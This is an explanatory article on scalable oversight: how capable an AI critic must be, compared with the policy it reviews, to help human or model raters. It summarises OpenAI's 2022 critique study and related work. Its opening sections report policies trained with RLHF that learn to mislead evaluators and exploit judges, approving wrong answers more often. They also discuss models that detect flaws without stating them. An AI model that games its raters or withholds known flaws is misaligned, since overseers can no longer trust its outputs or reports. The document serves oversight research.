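# How strong must an AI critic be, relative to the model it reviews, to help the rater?

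## Policy, critic and rater: what the capability gap is and how it is measured

An AI critic is a language model that points out flaws in another model's answer, so that whoever rates the answer can take them into account. Developers build critics because they train language models partly on ratings, and raters make more mistakes as answers become harder to check. The model whose answers are rated is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Since 2022, researchers have been measuring how capable a critic has to be, compared with the policy and the rater, to help the rater.

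Developers turn ratings into a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a sample of the policy's answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their scores, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The policy then writes many more answers, and a training algorithm shifts its weights towards those that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: $R^*$, true correctness; $R^{\text{human}}$, the judgment of a person in a hurry; and $R^{\text{train}}$, the reward model's imitation of that judgment. Training raises $R^{\text{train}}$ directly and the other two only to the extent that they agree with it. Raters' random mistakes mostly average out over many ratings, but the reward model learns the mistakes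 they make repeatedly, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

Wen and colleagues measured how bad this gets. Their evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot, they tried each program on an average of 2.4 simple tests. After RLHF, the programs were barely more likely to be correct, but evaluators approved them 14.3 percentage points more often, and the share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the reading questions, when the reward model was trained on ratings of that same task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The policies had seven billion parameters each, which is tiny by present standards, so the exact figures are out of date, but the mechanism persists. In Google DeepMind's *Debate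 Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a policy learned mathematics from a language model's verdicts. The judge's reward kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell.

A critic helps by searching for errors on the rater's behalf. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. When asked for the setting, the policy answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A rater who skimmed the story would probably have accepted the answer. With the critique, the rater only has to check the last line, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

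### Weaker than the policy, or weaker than the rater

Three abilities matter: the policy's ability to produce answers, the critic's ability to find and describe flaws, and the rater's ability to reach a verdict. A "weaker critic" can therefore be weaker than the policy or weaker than the rater. A critic far weaker than the policy will miss the policy's subtler errors, and one weaker than the rater may point out nothing that the rater would have missed. For example, a small model that reviews a large model's code for a customer who cannot program is weaker than the policy but stronger than the rater, and it could be quite useful.

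Experimenters tend to hold one of these comparisons fixed. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write both the summaries and the critiques, which made critic and policy equal in strength, and they used people as raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used one model as both policy and critic, but its rater was a less capable model. A model that serves as the rater is called a judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) likewise used weak judges as stand-ins for people who must one day supervise systems stronger than themselves. Researchers can run thousands of trials with judges at low cost, though a small model's blind spots may differ from a person's.

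The evidence is mixed on whether the critic must be better than the rater. In two of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and its critique brought no gain. In the 2022 study, labelers found the best model's critiques helpful substantially less often than critiques by people, but the model's critiques still led them to more flaws. Part of the difference is probably due to how the rater could use the help. Labelers saw up to eight short critiques, used the ones they found sound and ignored the rest. Mediocre critiques are worth having in that setting if a bad one takes little time to dismiss. A judge that receives one long argument for or against an answer has much less to choose from.

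### Why checking can be easier than producing

Critics, and human ratings in general, are used in the hope that people can check work they could not have done themselves. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of Sudoku and crossword puzzles, which take a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, add factorisation, since it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but trivial to check them by multiplying. A mathematical proof may take its author years, but a competent reader can go through it line by line.

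Critiques further reduce the rater's work, as two of the synthetic tasks in the 2022 study show. In one, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. Checking the whole sum takes about as much work as doing it. But the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be a 4, so the rater only has to add 5 and 9 and see that nothing carries over from the next column to the right, where both digits are 0. In the other task, 3-SAT, the model must assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause of a formula holds. A clause holds if at least one of its three conditions is met. With nine variables, there are 512 assignments to search. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the clauses, and checking the critique "this clause is not satisfied" takes three lookups.

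Saunders and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in such time. Let the rater be the polynomial-time computer, and let the model have unlimited power. If the rater has to demonstrate answers for the model to copy, training can reach only problems in P. If the rater merely checks answers, it can reach NP. With a critic, the rater merely has to recognise a valid criticism, and the problem takes the form

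$$\exists A \;\; \forall C : \text{ the rater does not accept } C \text{ as a flaw in } A,$$

in words, there is an answer $A$ against which no critique $C$ succeeds. Problems of this form make up the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, which most of them believe to be larger than NP. A critic of the critic would add a third level.

The analogy depends on treating the absence of a critique as proof that the answer is sound. This works for an unlimited critic, which finds a flaw whenever there is one. With a real critic, the absence of a critique is weak evidence unless the critic was good enough to find the flaw. For example, a rater can confirm a security hole in a program once it is pointed out, but no short check can confirm that there is none. Critics of modest ability should therefore be more useful for rejecting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

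Some tasks have no gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. Checking the output of a hash function, a procedure that scrambles data into a short code, requires computing the hash again. Checking is easier only in the reverse task of finding an input that yields a given code. In other tasks, explaining a flaw is harder than performing well. Saunders and colleagues note that a person may know how to smile well for a photograph but be unable to explain why another smile looks false. Their most serious example is a plan to solve climate change. It raises economic questions that a rater cannot settle by inspecting the plan, and the answers may depend on forecasts of what climate change will do. The critic's help is then as hard to check as the plan. Such cases matter most for supervising very capable systems, but almost none of the experiments test anything like them, because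 researchers need tasks with known answers to score performance.

Even where checking is easy in principle, people may check the wrong thing. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, though others can quickly confirm that the parts a visitor sees are working. The policies in the RLHF experiment learned to write programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of but were still partly wrong.

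For factual knowledge, the asymmetry also changes during training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish factual gaps between producing and checking from computational ones, such as 3-SAT, and aesthetic ones, such as recognising good prose. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested after each round of training whether the models could confirm and recall them. Models in all four families learned to confirm the facts before they could recall them, but this lead usually shrank as training continued. When the models were then trained on a changed version of a fact, they gave the new answer when asked for it but confirmed both the old and new versions, so their checking became less reliable even though it had been the easier task.

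### Measures of a gap and what each leaves out

People most readily compare models by parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in a model, and training compute, the amount of calculation used to set those weights. Both measure what a developer put into a model, and they are a fair guide to ability within one family, where the developer has built the models the same way. Across families, they don't account for differences in data and later training, and outsiders seldom have the figures for closed models.

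Saunders and colleagues faced this difficulty with five OpenAI models that differed in their pre-training data, so they ranked the models by fine-tuning loss. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts held-out examples of the task it was fine-tuned on, averaged per token and expressed in nats, a unit of information. Lower is better. Where their models were directly comparable, the loss correlated closely with parameter count, and it has the advantage of being measured on the same examples for every model. However, it requires fine-tuning all the models on the same data, and it combines different abilities into one number. Davidson and colleagues found that training loss could fall steadily while the gap between confirming and recalling opened, peaked and closed, so nobody could have located the gap from the loss curve.

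Solve rate is the share of problems that a model answers correctly by itself. Zhou and colleagues define it for a model $G$ and a problem $x$ as the probability that one sampled attempt reaches the right answer, estimate it from 64 attempts, and average over the problems. It is concrete and works for any model that one can query. It also depends heavily on the problems: on an easy set two very different models both score near 100%, and on a very hard one both score near zero. And it measures the policy's job. Solving and judging go together on the whole, but Zhou and colleagues found that the relation changes with difficulty, and Elasky and colleagues report that models which solved 60 to 74% of problems alone were right in 76 to 91% of cases when they judged answers. (A model that simply accepted all of its own answers would be right about as often as it solves, so the difference is roughly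 what the checking adds.)

Elo ratings, which come from chess, derive ability from wins and losses. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play games in which an overseer with rating $E_G$ tries to catch an opponent with rating $E_H$, and the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give each model an even chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Each model gets separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, which makes sense because skill at catching and skill at evading may not grow together. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They warn that these votes may reflect how well a model suits human taste more than how able it is. This is especially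 relevant here because one of the reward models in the RLHF experiment came from Chatbot Arena votes, and the policy trained on it gained 9.4 points of human approval with hardly any gain in correctness. A policy's persuasiveness, which a critic has to counter, can therefore raise its Arena rating.

The remaining measure is accuracy at judging, which is how often the critic and the judge each classify the same answers correctly. It is the closest measure to the critic's task, but it depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch a clearly smaller share of the errors as the models that write the answers get stronger. A judging score therefore applies only to a particular judge, policy and set of problems. A critic can also score well by detecting flaws that it cannot put into words, which does not help a rater.

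### Scoring a judge

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The false positive rate in the RLHF experiment is 100% minus the true negative rate, so accepting 65.1% of wrong answers means rejecting 34.9%. Suppose that a policy writes 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and that three judges review them.

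| | Accepts everything | Tosses a coin | Checks, imperfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted (TP) | 60 | 30 | 36 |
| Correct, rejected (FN) | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| Incorrect, rejected (TN) | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Incorrect, accepted (FP) | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| True negative rate | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.375 | 0.495 | 0.594 |

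The judge that accepts everything and the judge that checks have the same accuracy. If 90 of the 100 answers were correct, accepting everything would score 90%. But a judge that always accepts gives the policy the same reward whatever it writes, so the policy learns nothing. The judge that checks accepts 52 answers, of which 36 (69%) are correct, compared with 60% of the whole set, so training on its verdicts would push the policy toward correct answers.

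Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the class of correct answers and one for the class of incorrect answers. For the correct class, $F_1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$; for the incorrect class, $TN$ replaces $TP$. A judge that accepts every answer scores zero on the incorrect class, however rare that class is. Elasky and colleagues report that on their data, where the policy is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

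Macro-F1 is also biased towards judges that spread their verdicts over both classes. In the middle column, a judge that flips a coin scores 0.12 higher than one that blindly agrees, though its verdicts are no more informative. A commenter raised this problem on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the post that accompanies a paper by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. They replied by calculating what random guessing would score. On their main coding comparison, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after hearing a critic and 86.4% after hearing only the policy argue its own case. Random verdicts at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, compared with the measured difference of 14 points. They also recalculated their results with Youden's $J$, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one, which is zero for both uninformative judges in the table and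 0.2 for the one that checks. Zhou and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which ranks judges in the same order as $J$.

Davidson and colleagues apply a stricter correction, subtracting from a verifier's weighted accuracy the score it would get by always naming the more likely class. The checking judge in the table then scores zero (60% minus 60%). This standard is fair for a user deciding whether to believe a single answer, but too harsh for training, where it matters whether correct answers earn more reward on average than incorrect ones. The two kinds of error also differ in how much they harm training. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

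### Two pairs of models, three sizes of gap

Two pairings from their experiments show how far the measures can disagree. Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, have 122 and 35 billion parameters, a ratio of about 3.5. They solve 73.7% and 65.2% of 976 programming problems, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 are successive releases from Anthropic, which publishes no parameter counts. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The Opus models solve 60.5% and 28.8% of them, a gap of 31.7 percentage points, though their version numbers would suggest a modest step. The Elo formula converts these differences into about 70 Elo points for the Qwen pair and about 230 for the Opus pair, under the rough assumption that every problem is an opponent of the same strength.

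The Opus gap is much larger by solve rate, but the two gaps are similar when measured by accuracy at judging. Judging the policy's answers without any critique, the smaller Qwen model had a macro-F1 of 0.661 and Opus 4.5 had 0.621. After reading the critic's opening argument, they reached 0.846 and 0.761, each within three points of the critic's own score. The critic's lead over the judge was therefore roughly 18 points for Qwen and 14 for Opus, which are about the same given the three-point margin on each. Judging probably gives a different result from solving because an ARC puzzle comes with worked examples, on which a judge can test a proposed rule that it would never have found. Across the paper's five pairings, the benefit of a critic correlated with its lead in judging and not with the judge's raw ability, though five pairings is a small sample.

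## Critics and policies of five sizes: OpenAI's 2022 summarisation study

In the first substantial experiment with an AI critic, the critic was no stronger than the policy. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3-style language models to write summaries and to criticise them, and published the results in June 2022. Newer models have long surpassed theirs, and even at the time the models were no more capable than people, according to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). But the researchers varied the sizes of the critic and the policy independently, so they could see the effect of improving either one alone or both together.

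### One model in both roles

The task was topic-based summarisation. The policy received a passage and a question about one aspect of it, such as "Discuss Noël Oakeshott's family", and wrote up to a paragraph in response. Contractors, called labelers, wrote more than 6,000 such questions and summaries about short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. The researchers trained a first model on these and had the labelers criticise and improve its summaries. They then trained a new model and had the labelers judge its critiques. The final training set for this task held about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of whether a critique was helpful. The models learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

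A single model learned both to write and to critique, so as a critic it should have been able to recognise any mistake that it could recognise as a writer. It might still make mistakes that it could detect, because checking can be easier than producing. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured how often a model could find fault with its own work.

In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could think of. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, and labelers were told to read only as much as necessary. Each question came with three summaries: one by the best model, one written honestly by a labeler, and one in which the same labeler had deliberately hidden a flaw. Six labelers worked on each question, two per summary, one with model critiques and one without. Those with model critiques saw eight by the best model, minus duplicates, sorted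 by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

One question was about the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and its Ministry of Internal Affairs. According to the misleading summary, the ministry prevents offences "by the judges and ministry staff", but the passage gives it no authority over judges. The labeler without help criticised the summary for missing duties but overlooked the false claim about judges. The labeler with help adopted a model-written critique that identified it.

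### What the critiques changed

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that labelers found | 27% | 45% |
| Model summaries in which labelers found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Share of critiques that were valid, on misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The increase from 54% to 78% is weak evidence by itself, since a labeler who sees eight complaints may accept some that are wrong. The planted flaws are better evidence because whoever planted them knew what they were. The gain on those flaws is 18 percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

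The labelers who had planted the flaws also judged whether other people's critiques of those summaries were valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques written without help and 71% of those written with it. Together with the last row of the table, these shares imply that labelers wrote about 0.85 critiques per misleading summary without help and 1.35 with it, and that about two thirds of the additional critiques were valid. Invalid critiques rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, so a rater who lowers the score for every critique would mark down some sound work.

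The critic had no advantage over the people who planted the flaws or looked for them. The labelers without help probably missed flaws because they did not read closely enough, not because the flaws were too hard for them to find. Evaluating a summary takes a person about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues say the task is not hard. In an earlier trial, labelers without help spent 6.3 minutes and found 0.74 flaws per summary. With four critiques they spent 5.8 minutes and found 1.06, and with eight they spent 6.3 minutes and found 1.31. Labelers with critiques therefore took no longer overall, even though they had to read the bad critiques too. Most of the additional flaws were minor, typically omissions, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws.

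However, a rater in RLHF often has to choose between two answers rather than list the flaws in one. Saunders and colleagues first tried their critiques on that task, treating the combined verdict of five unassisted labelers as the truth. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model improved accuracy slightly, but within the noise, and the researchers dropped the approach because it needed too much labelling. This result is the closest to how a critic is actually used in training, and it suggests that a critic can help people find more flaws but still be too weak to change many of their choices.

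### Reading the grid

The assistance experiment used only the best model as a critic. To find out how much size matters, Saunders and colleagues had models of different sizes criticise their own and one another's summaries, and asked labelers whether each critique was helpful. They arranged the results in a grid, with the policy's size on the horizontal axis and the critic's size on the vertical axis, using fine-tuning loss as the measure of size.

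Labelers found no flaw in some summaries: fewer than 15% of the weakest policy's, but more than 30% of the strongest policy's. The critic had to write something even about these summaries, where no critique can be valid, so including them would have lowered a critic's score more when it reviewed a stronger policy. The grid therefore covers only summaries in which labelers had found a flaw.

An invented example with three sizes shows how such a grid works. Each cell gives the share of critiques that labelers find helpful.

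| | Weak policy | Middling policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong critic | 70% | 62% | 55% |
| Middling critic | 55% | 47% | 40% |
| Weak critic | 35% | 28% | 22% |

The critic stays the same along each row while the policy improves from left to right. The share falls, as it did in the real grid, which means that the flaws in a stronger policy's summaries are harder to identify as well as rarer. A developer who keeps an old critic for a new policy moves right along a row. The share rises up each column, where the policy stays the same and the critic improves. Columns therefore show the benefit of a critic larger than the policy.

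The diagonal from bottom left to top right contains the models criticising themselves. Two effects compete there. Let $h(c, p)$ be the share of helpful critiques when a critic of size $c$ reviews a policy of size $p$. When both have size $s$ and grow together, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,h(s,s) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial p}.$$

The first term is positive because larger critics are better, and the second is negative because larger policies are harder to criticise. The rows and columns show the sign of each term, but only the diagonal, where each model critiques its own summaries, shows which term is larger. The diagonal rises from 35% to 47% to 55% in the invented grid, and it also rose in the real one, so the critic's improvement outweighed the policy's. Self-critique still improved with size when Saunders and colleagues put the apparently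 flawless summaries back in, even though the larger models had more of them.

Where the diagonal rises, a critic can grow more slowly than the policy without becoming less helpful. To keep $h$ constant while the policy grows by one unit, the critic has to grow by $-\frac{\partial h / \partial p}{\partial h / \partial c}$ units, which is less than one. In the invented grid, a middling critic is helpful more often with a strong policy (40%) than a weak critic is with a weak policy (35%). Within the range of the 2022 models, then, a developer could have let the critic lag slightly further behind each larger policy and still received critiques that were helpful as often.

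OpenAI went further in its announcement, claiming that scale improves critique-writing more than summary-writing. The grid cannot show this directly because the two have no common unit. A critique also counted as helpful if it identified any real flaw, whether or not it was the worst one. In a separate measurement, the models detected some flaws that they did not state. Labelers could still fault nearly 70% of the strongest policy's summaries, so the grid does not cover policies whose flaws are rare, where a critic would be most useful.

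### Only large models could use their own critiques

The policy can also use critiques to revise its answers. After the critique that its summary should have mentioned a video game, the model rewrote the setting of the story about the quiet king as "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft". Saunders and colleagues compared such revisions with direct refinement, in which the model tries to improve its answer without a critique. In both cases, the model could keep the original if it estimated that the revision was no better.

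Large models improved their summaries both by revising from a critique and by refining directly, while small models gained little or nothing. Small models were exceptionally bad at revising from a critique when they could not keep the original summary. Even for large models, critiques seemed to beat direct refinement only if the model first wrote several and picked the one it rated most helpful. That takes extra computation, and using it to write eight direct refinements and choose the best may have worked better still. The evidence that critiques help the policy is therefore weaker than the evidence that they help labelers.

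The small models served as both critic and reviser, so either role could have caused the failure. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) separates the roles. In that study, the critic's size made little difference to the final answer, and even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters led to an answer better than the first draft. The small models of 2022 may therefore have failed mainly as revisers.

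### Does critique keep up with the policy?

Saunders and colleagues concluded, with several caveats, that the ability to critique keeps up with the ability to write convincing answers. The most basic caveat is that labelers decided what counted as a flaw. When two labelers compared the same critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time, and the published samples show how noisy the labels could be. One summary of a story about a world with an eighth day received three almost identically worded critiques for not mentioning the "Transitioners", but only one of them is labeled "helpful". In another sample, a labeler adopted a critique that a summary had confused a girl's mother with her father, marked the error as critical, and then gave the summary 7 out of 7.

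Random errors of this kind would add noise to the grid without biasing it, but systematic errors are more worrying. The critics learned from the same pool of labelers who later rated them, so a larger critic may score higher partly because it better predicts what those labelers like. Labelers also decided which summaries had flaws. If they overlook the subtle errors of strong policies, those summaries drop out of the grid and the remaining ones are easier to criticise, which makes the largest models look better than they are. This probably happened to some extent, since labelers found flaws in many more of the best model's summaries once they had help. The upward trend also appears across all summaries, where there is no such selection, which is somewhat reassuring.

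The researchers also used four synthetic tasks that needed no labelers, because a program could check both answers and critiques. The tasks were addition, 3-SAT, putting lists of words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own incorrect answers, but the trend was less consistent than for summaries. Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend".

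A second caveat concerns training data. All five summarisation models learned from the same critiques, most of which were of summaries by relatively capable models. A small model criticising its own poor summaries therefore had less relevant practice than a large model did, which would make the diagonal steeper. The researchers believed this effect was minimal. In the synthetic tasks, each model learned to criticise answers from a model of its own size, and the trend was less clear. This is a reason for some doubt, but the synthetic tasks differ from summarisation in so many other ways that the training data may have played no part.

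A year later, Luo, Lin and colleagues at Google found a similar dependence on the task in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023). They tested five sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model that is also long out of date, as both critics and answerers in a grid, using problems with known answers. The critic first analysed an answer and then declared it correct or incorrect, and only the verdict counted. On school mathematics, larger models were better at judging their own answers. In one example, the largest model failed to account for a free second pack of razors and calculated a price of 75 cents per razor, but identified the mistake when reviewing its answer and corrected the price to 25 cents. On questions that invite common misconceptions, models of every size judged their own answers at about chance level. On code, even the largest model's verdicts were only 54% accurate across the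 test set.

Luo and colleagues suggest that errors in mathematics are mostly slips, which a second look can catch, whereas a model with a misconception will still have it when acting as a critic. If so, a critic as strong as the policy it reviews should do well when the evidence is in front of it and badly when both have the same misconception. Summarisation is a favourable case because the critic can check the summary against the passage, so the 2022 result may not carry over to answers that depend on a model's stored knowledge.

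The last caveat is that none of the five models had been trained with reinforcement learning. They imitated human summaries and had no incentive to write flaws that a critic would miss. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold if both policy and critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Training only the policy this way could easily reverse the trend, since the policies that Wen and colleagues trained with RLHF became better at convincing evaluators without becoming much more correct. Larger policies may also exploit a judge sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policies of several sizes trained against one fixed model that reasoned before scoring them, and the largest policy reached the highest peak in quality but started to decline first. But critics can also improve through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI later trained its code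 critics that way, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes.

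## Flaws a model detects but does not state: the critique-discrimination gap

A critic can help a rater only with the flaws it states, and a model may detect flaws that it doesn't state. It may correctly answer that a summary has a flaw, but give an invalid or trivial complaint when asked what the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues point out that people have the same difficulty, since most can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. A critic as strong as the model it reviews could therefore still leave the rater unaware of flaws that the critic detects. In their 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much their models left unstated by comparing each model's ability to generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and write critiques.

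### Three ways to pick an answer

These abilities have no common unit, so the researchers used each one to choose answers and measured how good the chosen answers were.

- G is the average quality of a single answer sampled from the policy.
- D is the average quality of the better of two answers to the same question, as picked by the model's own flaw detector. The detector gives the probability that an answer contains a flaw, $\Pr[\text{Yes}]/(\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}])$, and the answer with the lower probability wins.
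- C is the average quality of the better of two answers, as picked by critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person checks both critiques, and the answer with the less severe valid critique wins. An invalid critique counts as the least severe of all. On the synthetic tasks, a program that knows the truth, called an oracle, does the checking.

Each gap is the second letter's score minus the first's:

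$$GD = D - G, \qquad GC = C - G, \qquad CD = D - C.$$

A positive GD gap means that the model can detect which of its own answers is worse, and a positive GC gap means that its critiques let a person do so. The critique-discrimination (CD) gap is positive if choosing answers with the detector yields better ones than choosing them with the checked critiques. A positive CD gap suggests that the model detects flaws it fails to describe.

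Saunders and colleagues measured the quality of summaries in several ways, including labelers' ratings out of 7 and the share of summaries without a flaw. They also used win rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers prefer the picked answer to an ordinary sample, with ties counting half. On this measure G is always 50%, and there is also a ceiling. Suppose a perfect judge picks the best of $N$ answers and labelers compare it with one of those $N$ at random. The two are the same answer with probability $1/N$, which is a tie, and otherwise the pick wins. The win rate is therefore at most $1 - \frac{1}{2N}$, or 75% for the best of two.

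The detector chooses between two answers to the same question, so only the order of its two scores matters. This avoids two problems with the simpler measure of how often the detector labels answers correctly. First, all the detectors were trained on the same data, but weak policies write flawed answers much more often than strong ones, so a detector's accuracy would depend partly on whether the rate at which it flags answers happened to suit the policy. Second, a detector could score well by recognising hard questions, on which most answers are flawed, without detecting anything about the answer itself.

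Picking the best of several answers also takes less compute than training and helps predict its effect. If a signal picks out better answers, a policy trained on it should improve, at least at first.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a policy has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, and it writes 100 pairs of independent answers. On average, both answers are right in 16 pairs and both are wrong in 36. Choosing between the two answers matters only in the remaining 48 pairs, where one is right and the other wrong.

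| How the answer is picked | Right picks in the 48 mixed pairs | Correct answers kept, out of 100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (G) | 24 | 40 | 50% |
| By checked critiques (C) | 34 | 50 | 55% |
| By the flaw detector (D) | 39 | 55 | 57.5% |
| By an oracle | 48 | 64 | 62% |

The GD gap is 15 percentage points, the GC gap is 10, and the CD gap is 5. No method of picking can get more than 64% correct, because 36 pairs contain no correct answer. The detector gains 15 of the 24 available points, and the critiques gain 10.

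The last column follows from a formula for tasks on which answers are simply right or wrong:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1 + \text{ACC} - \text{ACC}_G}{2},$$

where $\text{ACC}$ is the accuracy of the picked answers and $\text{ACC}_G$ that of single samples. The oracle reaches only 62%, well short of 75%, since two right answers or two wrong ones always tie. Gaps in win rate are also half as large as gaps in accuracy on such tasks, so the CD gap of 5 points becomes 2.5.

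### What the 2022 models left unstated

The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap depended on the task. It was positive for summarisation and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique must name an unsatisfied clause. It was negative for addition, for RACE (multiple-choice questions about a text) and, in an appendix, for alphabetical ordering.

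For summarisation, the gap stayed roughly constant across the five model sizes. It may have shrunk with size on most of the synthetic tasks, but it rose on RACE. Using critiques to pick answers on RACE already worked almost as well as using an oracle, so the gap probably rose because the detector was catching up. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps are specific to each task and that it is unclear whether anyone can close the critique-discrimination gap in general.

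The gap can be negative because the person or oracle discards invalid critiques, which gives C access to the truth that D does not have. A model can therefore get credit for describing flaws that it cannot detect. For example, suppose that a critic cannot tell whether a sum is right, but it always recomputes one digit and presents the result as a correction. The oracle accepts the critique if the answer had that digit wrong and rejects it otherwise. The critiques then separate good sums from bad ones, although the critic never detected which was which. Lucky guesses count too. If one answer is wrong in a RACE item with two questions and four options each, a critic that guesses blindly which answer is wrong and which option should replace it will succeed one time in six.

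Writing a critique may also help the model think, because it gives the model a sentence or two to work through the problem, whereas the detector has to answer yes or no immediately.

Checking gives an advantage when a person does it, but Saunders and colleagues expected this advantage to shrink in very large models, because these would learn to predict which critiques a person accepts. They proposed a variant of C that replaces the person with the model's own estimate of whether its critique is helpful. They suspected that this variant would fall below D on the tasks with a negative gap, but did not test it.

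The opposite error is also possible, where the gap is positive even though the model has no flaw to state. The summarisation models learned to imitate many labelers, some more careful than others. A detector may recognise a careless labeler's style and predict a flaw without having found one. Such predictions would often be right, which would raise D, but training the model to write critiques could not turn them into useful comments. The CD gap for summaries therefore probably includes some detection of this kind, and nobody has measured how much.

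Two further tests suggest that style and noisy labels do not explain the whole gap. In the first, Saunders and colleagues had the model write eight critiques of each summary, and a person judged the summary by the most severe valid one. This method picked better summaries than using a single critique, but still seemed to fall short of the detector.

The second test used pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, written by the same labeler. The correct answer was therefore known without anyone having to find the flaw, and the labeler's usual style could not reveal it, though an attempt to mislead may leave its own traces. The detector scored both summaries directly. The critic wrote several critiques of each, and the model scored them for helpfulness, with no human check. Using the best critique to choose between the summaries became more accurate as the number of critiques grew,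 but it never matched the detector and appeared to level off below it. One possible reason is that valid nitpicks scored as high for helpfulness as serious objections.

### A constant gap and a critic that keeps pace

Critics can become steadily more useful even if the CD gap stays constant. Suppose a small model's critiques reach a win rate of 55% and its detector 60%, while a large model's reach 60% and 65%. The gap is 5 points for both models, but the large model's critiques are better. Something like this seems to have happened with the summaries, where the GC gap may have increased slightly with size. Whether assistance keeps pace with the policy depends on C and on how hard the policy's flaws are to describe. The size grid of the 2022 study measured this more directly.

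The constant gap counts against the hope that scale alone will make models describe all the flaws they detect. Raters of a large model's summaries would get more help than raters of a small model's, but would still miss flaws that the model detects but does not describe. Saunders and colleagues consider the worst case, a negative GC gap on a task that raters can judge only with the help of critiques. The policy can write some good answers, but the critic cannot explain why the others are worse, so raters have no reason to prefer the good ones. Training would push the policy toward answers that merely look good.

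Some results suggested that the 2022 critiques would not have withstood much training. Using critiques to pick the best summary worked better with four summaries than with two, but possibly worse with eight than with four. The results were noisy, but one would expect such a decline if some bad summaries attract only weak critiques and a wider search finds them.

Because D is higher than C, developers who have correct labels to train the detector on have good reason to leave out the critique and reward the policy according to the detector. But raters usually supply the labels, and critics are meant for tasks on which raters make mistakes. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a security vulnerability that is common but that no one has discovered. Raters would label code containing it as safe, and a detector trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critic trained to make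 claims that raters can verify might still point it out. On such tasks, critiques could pick better answers than the detector does, and the main obstacle would be vulnerabilities that the critic cannot explain to a person. Saunders and colleagues also argue that people can better predict how a trained system will behave in new situations when they can follow the reasoning behind its reward.

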